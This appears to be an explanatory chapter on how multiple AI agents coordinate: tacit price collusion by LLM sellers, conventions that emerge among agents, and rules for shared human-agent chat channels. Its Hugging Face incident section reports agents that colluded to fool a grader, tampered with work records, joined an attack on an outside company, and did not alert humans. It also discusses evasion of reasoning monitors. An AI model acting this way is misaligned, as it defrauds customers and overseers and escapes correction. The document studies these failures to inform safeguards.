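Most of the evidence on tacit collusion comes from pricing experiments, where researchers can calculate what competing sellers should charge and measure how much more customers pay. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, simulated a market with two sellers whose products cost $1 each to make. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

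100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (1 + e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)))

units per round. The cheaper product sells more, but some customers prefer the other one and some buy neither.

If each seller sets the best price for itself given what the other charges, both end up at $1.47 and earn $22.29 per round. Economists call this the competitive price, or Nash equilibrium. A monopolist who owned both companies would charge $1.92 for each product and earn $33.75 from each.

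Suppose both sellers charge $1.92. By the formula, one of them could cut its price to $1.66 and earn about $41 that round. If the other seller then drops to the competitive price and both stay there, the seller that made the cut will have earned about $63 after two rounds, compared with $67.50 if it had left its price alone. Undercutting therefore pays only if the rival doesn't respond, or if the seller cares little about later rounds. Two sellers can learn this from experience without contacting each other.

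### Programs that learned to punish

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple pricing programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of how much each one earns in the long run. When one program undercut the other, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to high prices. The result held when the researchers varied costs, demand and the number of sellers.

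The punishment makes this a clear case of tacit collusion. The two Amazon sellers with the $23.7 million book also pushed prices up together, but neither punished the other.

Critics doubted that companies would ever use such programs because, as Fish and colleagues explain, Q-learning needs long, costly training and competitors can easily exploit programs that use it. But there is some evidence from real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that pricing algorithms at German petrol stations raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them.

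### Language models start with a head start

A language model needs no such training period, because it has already learned about prices and competition from text. Fish and colleagues gave each seller a GPT-4 agent and told it to maximise long-run profit. In each of 300 rounds, the agent read the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself, then set a new price. The agents could not send messages, and their instructions did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also a program.

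The researchers compared two prompts that differed in only a few lines, running each one 21 times. One included a reminder not to undermine profitability, and the other included a note that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. With the note about undercutting, the average price settled at $1.69, almost halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. With the profitability reminder, prices were much higher, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and profits were close to a monopolist's.

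An owner could easily choose either wording without thinking about competition. When the researchers asked agents with each prompt whether undercutting usually sells more, all of them said yes, so the second prompt did not lower prices by giving the agents new information.

Rewording the instructions can also fail to have the intended effect. In another version, the researchers told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make undercutting more tempting. The average price stayed at $1.69, and the agents mentioned price wars in their notes more often than before.

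Models have improved a great deal since the original tests, but the problem remains. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was $1.79, and average profits were a little under halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. The results also extended to auctions. When the researchers stressed in the prompt that low bids bring higher profits, two bidding agents each earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% when the researchers stressed that high bids win more often.

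### Were the agents punishing each other?

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound their simulations and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged 3.9 cents more on average than in the original run. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 3.8 cents. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes in both cases, but that can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. What the agents wrote about price wars therefore affected their prices.

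The evidence for actual punishment is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimate how agents responded when a competitor changed its price, and find a pattern consistent with reward and punishment. But by their estimates, if a competitor cut its price by ten cents, an agent with the first prompt would cut its own by only about one cent in the next round, building up to about two cents if the competitor kept its price down. In the worked example, the threat of a 45-cent drop made undercutting unprofitable.

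The researchers also matched an agent with the first prompt against one with the second. The second agent charged less and earned more, and the first apparently didn't retaliate enough to cancel out that advantage. The first agent did charge less than it would have against a copy of itself, so the agents were reacting to each other and not just repeating a shared habit. Customers would pay too much whatever caused the high prices, but the cause may have been caution about starting a price war more than punishment like that of the Q-learning programs.

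### Which differences break it up

Most of these experiments paired an agent with a copy of itself, which might make coordination unusually easy. Keppo and colleagues tested sellers that differed from one another, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
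|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2 to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The experiment with less data is similar to the test of hiding agents from each other. Limiting what one agent knew about the other removed about two thirds of the increase, which suggests that most of it depended on the agents watching each other. If they had only shared a preference for high prices, the limit should have made little difference.

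Using models of different sizes made almost no difference to the final price. The larger model led in setting a high price and the smaller one followed, although they took longer to reach it. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, different prompts did not bring prices down to the competitive level either. Owners therefore can't assume that any variety among agents will prevent collusion. Adding sellers helped, but only from the fourth onwards.

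Keppo and colleagues also found that agents running on GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. Asking an agent whether it would collude is less useful. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, it said it would not help with collusion, although the same family of models had kept prices high in their experiments.

Reading an agent's reasoning may not be enough either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. It measured whether each model's written reasoning accurately described its intentions and whether it matched what drove its prices. The most collusive model was open about its intention to cooperate, but its reasoning did not match the causes of its prices. The model whose reasoning matched best still charged more than the competitive price. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring a model's reasoning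 can't be the only safeguard.

### From a simulated market to a chat

These markets are much simpler than real ones. The agents sold one product each, knew their costs and faced no new competitors. According to Fish and colleagues, companies including the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic have begun to use generative AI for pricing. But Keppo and colleagues say the practice is too recent for large-scale public data, so nobody knows how much language-model agents have raised prices outside the laboratory.

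The experiments may understate the problem in one respect, because their agents could communicate only through prices, whereas agents in a shared channel can write to each other. Fish and colleagues point to an experiment by Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the office shop, in which models that had other ways to communicate used them to collude. Agents that can agree explicitly have less need to infer each other's intentions from behavior.

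Collusion can also occur between an online marketplace and its sellers, rather than among competing sellers. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research on this "vertical" tacit collusion, in which the marketplace and sellers independently learn strategies that together exploit the weaknesses of customers' shopping agents. The customers lose money even though the marketplace and sellers never make an agreement.

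Something similar could conceivably happen among agents that check each other's work. Suppose Tester and Planner review each other's reports every day, and each remembers the reviews it received. If harsh reviews bring harsh reviews in return, both may learn to be lenient, and Marta's team, as outsiders, would suffer. The pricing experiments don't show that this happens, but they suggest how to look for it. Marta could have Tester write one harsh review and see how Planner responds over the next few days.

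### Settling on a meaningless choice

Agents can also coordinate when they have nothing to gain from it. Giordano De Marzo of the University of Konstanz and colleagues tested this in a study first released as *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) and later published in *Science Advances*. According to Öz's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026), every agent began with one of two arbitrary options. The researchers repeatedly picked one agent, showed it what all the others had chosen and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for matching and no instruction to follow the majority. With most of the ten models tested, agents still tended to pick the more popular option, and small leads could grow until the whole group agreed.

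The researchers found that one mathematical law fitted every model, with a single number that differed between them. They call this number the majority force, and it measures how strongly the most popular choice attracts an agent. The same law describes how the atoms in a magnet line up. In the standard version of the magnet model, if one option leads the other by a share m, an agent picks it with probability

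1 / (1 + e^(−2βm))

where β is the majority force. Suppose 60% of agents favour option A and 40% favour option B, so that m is 0.2. If β is 0.5, each agent picks A with a probability of 55%, and the lead tends to shrink. If β is 2, the probability is 69%, and the lead tends to grow. The dividing line is a β of 1.

The majority force also depends on group size, and above a certain size agreement becomes extremely unlikely. Öz reports that this limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and around 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement with 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. More capable models could generally agree in larger groups.

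This is a convention rather than tacit collusion, because no outsider loses and nobody needs to punish anyone. It also isn't an information cascade, because the agents had no evidence of their own to disregard. De Marzo told Öz that the results show "a basic ingredient" of coordination but not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

The agents in this experiment saw a complete tally of everyone's choices. Agents in a chat rarely see that, but they do see which file name, template or meeting time the others have used. A team with several agents may therefore end up with a standard way of doing things that no person chose. In the tangram game run by Chen and colleagues, people similarly took up the agents' wording when agents were the large majority. A shared standard is often useful, but people may find it awkward to change once every agent follows it.

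### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of agents it had meant to isolate from one another, but the agents found each other and began to cooperate on a very large scale. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days to carry out the investigation.

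The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible to solve as intended. Some agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found a place where they could leave messages for one another. Santos Paulo (2026) reports in *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* that 1,206 agents eventually took part. METR counted over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, most of them about ways to fool the automated grader. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn how the grader worked.

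No person told the agents to cooperate, but once they had found each other they made many explicit agreements. They handed out assignments, asked each other to hold off, vetoed proposals and occasionally traded favours. Agents also took risks with their own tasks to get information for the others. In one case, other agents pressed one to keep its promise to run an experiment that would probably make it fail.

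The messages also contain a convention whose origin METR could trace. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox where others could write to it, but nobody did. About five hours later, another agent created one too, apparently without having seen the first, and asked others to use it. Later, an agent looked at a similar mailbox and wrote that it would follow the "new convention". The first two mailboxes look like identical behavior that two agents arrived at separately, while the later agent copied a mailbox it had seen.

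About 95% of the agents ran on the same internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed far too short to interpret, and suggests that similar models doing similar tasks already shared much of the context. A researcher also told METR that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations, but the investigation did not examine how much this mattered.

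Copies of the same model can compete as well as cooperate. *The agents, they just want to talk* (snats) describes a hobbyist's experiment in which five copies of GPT-5.6 shared a folder and were told to survive as long as possible on a limited supply of tokens. In one run they left each other helpful notes, though their instructions had suggested leaving notes in the folder. In another they took tokens from each other, with one agent taking 1,750 from another. Two short runs are too few to establish which outcome is more common.

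### How the group overrode objections

Agents at OpenAI often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. METR found one agent that refused to take part and another that avoided the most damaging actions.

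The group sometimes restrained its members. One agent considered emailing a researcher for access to private data and first asked the other agents for consent. Another objected that this would be manipulative, and the first agent dropped the idea. But neither asked a person. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans, and none did. Some agents treated the message board as the authority they should report problems to.

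The agents also wrongly believed that the grader would read a record of their work and reject answers they had obtained improperly, so they spent days looking for ways around this check and tampering with the records. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, but the group did not discover this, even with so many agents working on the problem.

METR's account has its own limits. There was far too much text for people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents for much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators warn that the agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Santos Paulo that OpenAI had given the investigators limited access and a "very tightly bracketed" scope.

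OpenAI argues in its technical report that the safeguards in its products would have detected the incident. It also plans to monitor agents' reasoning more closely. This might have worked in July, when many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but Lee and Park's results are a reason not to rely on it alone.

No people took part in the agents' channel, so the incident can't show how the group would have responded to someone who objected. It was also unusual in that hundreds of agents were stuck on similar tasks and wanted to fool the same grader. Agents in an office channel usually have different jobs and much less reason to join forces. The incident still matters for mixed groups because it shows that agents can treat other agents' requests as instructions and other agents' behavior as permission. Planner could likewise go ahead with something Marta had ruled out because Scribe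 told it to.

### Do agents take each other's side against people?

In the Singapore experiment on persuasion and the Osaka experiment with AI coworkers, several agents took the same side against one human participant. The researchers had assigned the agents their positions, so these studies show how people respond to a united group of agents but not whether agents form one by themselves.

In a less artificial example, agents in the AI Village spent four days searching for a contact list that had never existed, even though people kept telling them so. To the people in the chat, this must have looked like agents trusting each other over humans. But the agents also had the false claim in their own memory files, so each might have ignored the correction even if it had been working alone. Agents can also have good reasons to resist a person together, as when two agents in *Agents of Chaos* turned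 down a suspicious request.

Researchers could test whether agents favour other agents because they are agents by showing them the same dispute between a person and an agent twice, with the names swapped the second time. If they supported whichever argument had the agent's name on it, they would be taking sides. If they supported the same argument both times, they would be responding to its content or sharing a blind spot.

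Marta can do a simpler version of this in her own channel. If Planner and Scribe both reject Priya's objection to Monday, she can put the objection to each in a new conversation without the other's reply. If both still reject it, they probably reached the same view separately, though perhaps by making the same mistake. If one changes its answer, its earlier agreement probably depended on what the other had said.

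## Which rules keep a shared space usable?

Marta can't start a new conversation with each agent about every doubtful message, so her channel also needs standing rules about who may post, when and how much. Engineers wrote the first rules of this kind long before language models existed, to stop simple programs from answering each other forever.

### Notices and out-of-office replies

Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an older system of text channels, has two commands for sending a message. *Internet Relay Chat Protocol* (Oikarinen and Reed, 1993) distinguishes them by a single rule that no program may automatically reply to a message sent as a "notice". A program that always answers with notices can't start a loop, because any program that receives one has to stay silent. The rule also applies to servers, which may not even return an error message. Oikarinen and Reed meant it for "automatons",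 which already included programs controlled by an AI.

If every agent in a channel posted only notices, the reply number R (the average number of agent messages that one agent message triggers) would be zero, but the agents could not work together in the channel.

Email needed less strict rules. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) proposed several that overlap. Programs should label their messages as automatic, and the label should distinguish replies from messages sent unprompted, such as on a timer. Other programs should not answer either kind. An out-of-office program should reply only if the message lists its owner as a recipient, and should not send the same notice to the same person twice within several days (seven by default). Its replies should be short. An automated service should reply from an address that reaches the person who maintains it.

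The overlap is useful because any one rule can fail. If an old program doesn't label its messages, another program may answer it once, but the seven-day limit then ends the exchange. Moore's recommendations cover only email, not instant messaging, but they include some form of five of the eight rules compared below.

### Telegram's change of course

Telegram's *Bots FAQ* explains that bots originally could not see each other's messages, whatever their settings, because they might get stuck in "unwelcome loops". On 7 May 2026, Telegram's *Guest AI Bots, Bot-to-Bot Chats, Chat Automation, Custom AI Styles* announced that bots could now respond to other bots.

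Telegram still limits which messages bots receive from each other. According to its *Bot-to-bot communication*, a bot in a group normally receives another bot's message only if the message addresses it in a command or replies to it directly. At least one of the two bots must also have the new mode switched on. To receive all the other bots' messages, a bot needs the new mode and must also either be an administrator of the group or have its privacy mode switched off. Privacy mode, which is on by default, limits a bot to messages that concern it.

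Telegram now requires developers to make sure that exchanges between bots end. It recommends ignoring repeated messages, limiting how often a bot replies (for example, to once every few seconds), and capping the length of an exchange, both overall and for each pair of bots. A bot must also cope with another bot that replies instantly and continuously. Telegram may restrict bots that handle loops badly.

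Of these safeguards, only the cap reliably ends a loop. Ignoring repeated messages works against simple scripts, but a language model can phrase the same thank-you differently each time. A limit of one reply every three seconds still lets a bot send 28,800 messages a day. Telegram used to make loops between bots impossible and now relies on developers to stop them, although a loop between two bots ends if either has a working cap.

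### Eight rules compared

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reply only when mentioned | Reply loops, crowding out | Agents don't volunteer corrections |
| Limit messages and turns | Reply loops, drift | Useful exchanges end early |
| Limit length and speed | Crowding out | Less evidence in each message |
| Label agents visibly | People mistake agents for people | People may judge the label instead of the argument |
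| Give people priority | Crowding out | Delays when people are away |
| Collect independent first answers | Copied mistakes | More answers to read |
| Name a human owner | Faults that nobody can stop | Less privacy for owners |
| Halt automatically | Runaway exchanges | False alarms and interrupted work |

None of these rules directly prevents tacit collusion, because agents can coordinate through prices or habits without breaking any of them.

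### Mentions and turn limits with five agents

In the earlier example, five agents each had a 20% chance of answering any message. R was 0.8, and each human message led to five agent messages on average.

Suppose the agents instead reply only when a message names them. If one agent message in ten names another agent, R falls to 0.1. A person who names one agent then gets an average of

1 / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.1

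agent messages. Agents that always hand over to one another can still keep an exchange going, unless the owner lets only people's mentions count, which reduces R to zero.

A turn limit caps the length of a chain, in which each agent message answers the one before. With a limit of two, an agent may answer a person and other agents may answer that agent, but nobody may answer them. If n is the number of agents, p the chance of answering and D the limit, the average number of agent messages is

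np × (1 + r + r² + … + rᴰ⁻¹), where r = (n − 1)p

With five agents, a 20% chance of answering and a limit of two, this gives 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 messages. Other agents prompted 0.8 of those, so R is now 0.8 / 1.8, or 0.44. The table also shows the results for a 30% chance, which without a limit could lead to a runaway exchange.

| Rule | R (20% chance) | Messages (20%) | R (30% chance) | Messages (30%) |
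|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.80 | 5 | 1.20 | no limit |
| Chains of up to three | 0.59 | 2.4 | 0.73 | 5.5 |
| Chains of up to two | 0.44 | 1.8 | 0.55 | 3.3 |
| Agents answer only people | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

This works only if the software counts chains correctly. A timer starts a new chain, so a turn limit alone won't stop an agent that posts every half hour. If one agent passes work to another by email, the software may also miss the connection.

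A short limit can also end a discussion at a bad moment. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, new errors peaked in the second round, so stopping there would leave no time to correct them. But customer agents in the Salesforce study began echoing sellers at turn 7.6 on average, and a limit could end many such conversations before the echoing began. The case for both rules rests mainly on arithmetic and engineering experience, since these studies did not compare different limits in groups that included people.

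### Can agents learn when to stay silent?

An agent that reads every message and decides for itself when to speak would be more flexible than one that waits for a mention, but *Beyond What to Say* (2026) explains why that decision is difficult in a text chat. Each message is complete as soon as it appears, so there is no end of a turn to detect, and the agent has to decide at every moment whether to contribute.

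In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the decision of when to post separately from what to say. They had 89 people chat in groups of two to four about research topics or plans for a trip or event. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped their group. They marked the best moment for each message and the range of turns in which they would have accepted it. The researchers then gave each message to 15 models, which read the conversation one turn at a time and decided after every turn whether to post the message, which they could not take back.

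| Who chose the moment | Matched someone's best moment | Within someone's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models that could see five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models with the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| People from outside the group, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

The models' main error was speaking too soon. By everyone's standards, 46.4% of their messages in live decisions were too early and only 1.0% were too late. Outsiders were too early 39.7% of the time, which seems slightly better, but they made only 192 choices, so the difference could be chance.

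Even a small tendency to speak too soon adds up over a conversation. Suppose the right moment comes after turn 20, and at each of those turns the agent has a 3% chance of posting too early. The chance that it does so at some point is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

The models' written reasoning suggests a possible source of such a tendency. In 92.8% of decisions to post, the only stated reason was that the message was relevant to the current turn. The option of waiting appeared explicitly in 0.14%.

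Wang and colleagues tested one message at a time, with no other agents in the chat. They also compared live decisions with preferences that people formed after reading the whole conversation. The results therefore don't show whether a well-timed message would have improved the discussion, or what happens when five agents see the same chance to speak.

Agents can also be too quiet. *Speak for Me* (Khan, Kirstein and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that stand in for an absent person at a meeting. With only a prompt to guide them, the agents stayed silent at 51.4% of the points where the person would have had something to say. They had to work out what to contribute, whereas the agents in the previous study had a finished message ready to post. This may explain why the agents in this study spoke too rarely and those in the previous one spoke too soon.

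Developers can train models to choose when to speak and when to stay silent. *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) generated 16,000 artificial group conversations in which an agent either spoke or produced a symbol for silence at every turn. Models trained on these examples still missed about half of the occasions when they should have spoken. The paper then used reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, with different weights for unnecessary interruptions and missed occasions. This reduced the misses to about 20%. But a model can miss fewer occasions just by talking more, so an owner also needs to know how often it interrupts.

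Another approach is to let the agent think privately before it speaks. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) models an agent's motivation to speak instead of predicting whose turn is next. The agent forms thoughts during the conversation and scores how strong a reason it has to express each one. Instructions can also make silence an ordinary choice. *From Dyads to Groups* (2026), an experiment on emotional support, put two agents in a chat with one person. Their prompt instructed them to write "No Reply" if they had nothing to say, and to keep the person at the centre when they responded to each other.

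### Giving people priority

A simple way to give people priority is to let agents speak only when the people have stopped. *Diplomat* (Hogan et al., 2021) describes a discussion agent that suggested links and topics after two minutes of silence. It also addressed anyone who had not spoken for eight messages, or who had written more than half of a run of eight or more messages. Such an agent is a facilitator because it manages the discussion instead of taking a side.

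*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later facilitator with more detailed rules, which a language model wrote itself after studying transcripts and feedback from groups of three people. The final 53 rules included staying silent during rapid exchanges, holding back after one person asked another a question, and waiting longer after a controversial claim.

The researchers compared 462 live conversations that used these rules with 432 earlier ones in which the facilitator had followed instructions written by experts. With the new rules, the facilitator posted 24.7% fewer messages and used 29.0% fewer words. Participants' reports of friction and anger fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale.

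The restraint may have made agreement less likely. Groups agreed slightly less often in both tasks that required agreement, choosing a charity (83.8%, compared with 88.2%) and negotiating over money (89.6%, compared with 90.3%). These differences could be due to chance. The researchers also did not assign groups to the two versions at random, and the second set of participants had lower expectations of AI facilitators from the start. Every group had a facilitator, so the study can't show whether people would have done better alone.

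### Facilitators and $7,200 for charity

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) did include groups without a facilitator. In total, 879 people completed its two studies, in which groups of three discussed how to divide a real donation budget of $7,200 among nine charities. Each group held three five-minute discussions, each about three of the charities. Before and after each discussion, members privately stated how they would divide the money. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the final donations.

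The first study compared three models as facilitators. The second study had 675 participants. Each group had one discussion without a facilitator, one with an agent that summarised, and one with an agent that followed a list of principles, such as asking for reasons when people agreed too quickly.

Facilitators did not significantly increase agreement. There was little room for improvement, because the typical group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard. But the messages were no more evenly divided among the three people than before, and people wrote slightly fewer (14 per discussion instead of 15). Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

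People's preferences are also a poor guide to whether an agent is crowding them out. In the first study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an average of 539 words in five minutes, while the three people together wrote 116. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote 579 words to the people's 100. Participants preferred both models to Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, which wrote 226 words and left people slightly more room to talk.

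The facilitators also changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the agent that followed principles, and 3.8 points lower with the one that summarised, than with no facilitator. Based on the transcripts, the agents may have given unusual proposals more weight by repeating and formalising them. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and did not test the explanation separately. Scribe did much the same in Marta's channel when its note recorded Planner's suggested date as settled. A rule for summaries could require the agent to say who proposed what and whether anyone has accepted it.

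### Shorter messages and separate answers

Limits on length and speed give people time to read. In Brodsky's *When AI Goes MultiPlayer*, a developer describes a workshop in which three agents take turns guiding a team. The first users could not keep up with the agents' long messages, so the developers split these into short ones with pauses between them. They also added a six-second delay before each handover between agents. Brodsky argues that the right pause depends on how many people are present, how much they have just read and whether someone has asked a direct question. This is one team's experience with a handful of groups, but the students in the ethics discussion also complained about the volume and speed of text.

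Short messages can leave out the evidence that others need to check a claim. If Tester writes only that the payment page fails, Planner can't tell that it worked on three of five phones. A link to the full test results would provide that evidence and keep the message short.

In Brodsky's workshop, people also wrote their first answers privately, and the software then showed all of them at once. This prevents people from copying whoever speaks first, but one user complained that the requests for answers came at "weird times" and repeated what the group had already discussed. The evidence for independent answers is stronger with agents. In *POIROT*, agents identified the cause of a failure most accurately when they voted without reading each other's reviews.

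A mixed group could combine the two. Marta could ask Joel and Priya to write down their preferred dates before any agent's recommendation appears. The software would hold the agents' answers and then post them in one message. This would not help with mistakes the agents share.

### Labels, owners and halts

A label shows people which members of the conversation are agents and lets programs identify messages they should not answer. It could also name the model, so Priya would know that three matching recommendations came from three copies of the same system.

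Naming each agent's owner tells people whom to contact when the agent misbehaves. The best evidence for this rule comes from Wikipedia, where editors knew whom to contact about bots approved by the Bot Approvals Group but had no agreed way to reach TomWikiAssist's operator. But an owner may be asleep or away, and may not want a group of strangers to know who they are.

Automatic halts can stop runaway bots when nobody is watching. Telegram prevents a bot from sending more than 20 messages a minute in a group, and OpenClaw's guard uses the same number for a pair of bots. Two bots exchanging 15 messages a minute would stay below both limits but produce 21,600 messages a day. A halt could instead be triggered by the number of agent messages since a person last wrote, which would catch slow loops as well as fast ones. This would sometimes interrupt agents working properly overnight, so the owner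 needs a way to let them continue. As in the futures market, a halt works better if it stops everyone at once.

### When the rules conflict

Suppose Joel tells the channel that the payment page has passed all its tests. Tester has a record showing that it hasn't, but Joel didn't name Tester, so a mention rule keeps Tester silent. In the conversations that Nama and colleagues generated, 86% of the agent's contributions came when nobody had addressed it. This suggests how much a strict mention rule could exclude, though the figure doesn't measure real groups, because a language model wrote the conversations under instructions to include the agent.

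Some mention rules limit what an agent may read, and others limit only what it may post. Under Telegram's privacy mode, a bot normally wouldn't receive Joel's message. An owner who wants corrections could let Tester read every message but post without a mention only when it has evidence that a message is wrong. *Jarvis* (2026) reports that *Inner Thoughts* and two other systems don't base their decision to speak on whether the group has missed or misstated a checkable fact. The exception for corrections gives an agent access to more of people's conversation. It also needs its own limit, or five agents may all post the same correction.

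Labelling an argument as AI-written can make people less willing to accept it, even if it's good. In Chen and colleagues' tangram game, players in groups where up to half the members were agents were less willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it. The players were guessing, so the result doesn't show what a true label would do. To find out, researchers could show people the same argument with and without the label. Some caution about agents is reasonable, especially when several share a model. A team could announce that agents are taking part, hide everybody's name while people judge the first answers, and then reveal who wrote each one.

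Splitting long messages can undermine a limit on replies. If each of the five agents posts every answer in three parts, and the others treat each part as a new message, R rises from 0.8 to 2.4. People get shorter messages, but the agents' replies to one another can now keep multiplying. The software can avoid this by showing people the three parts separately and passing them to the other agents as one message.
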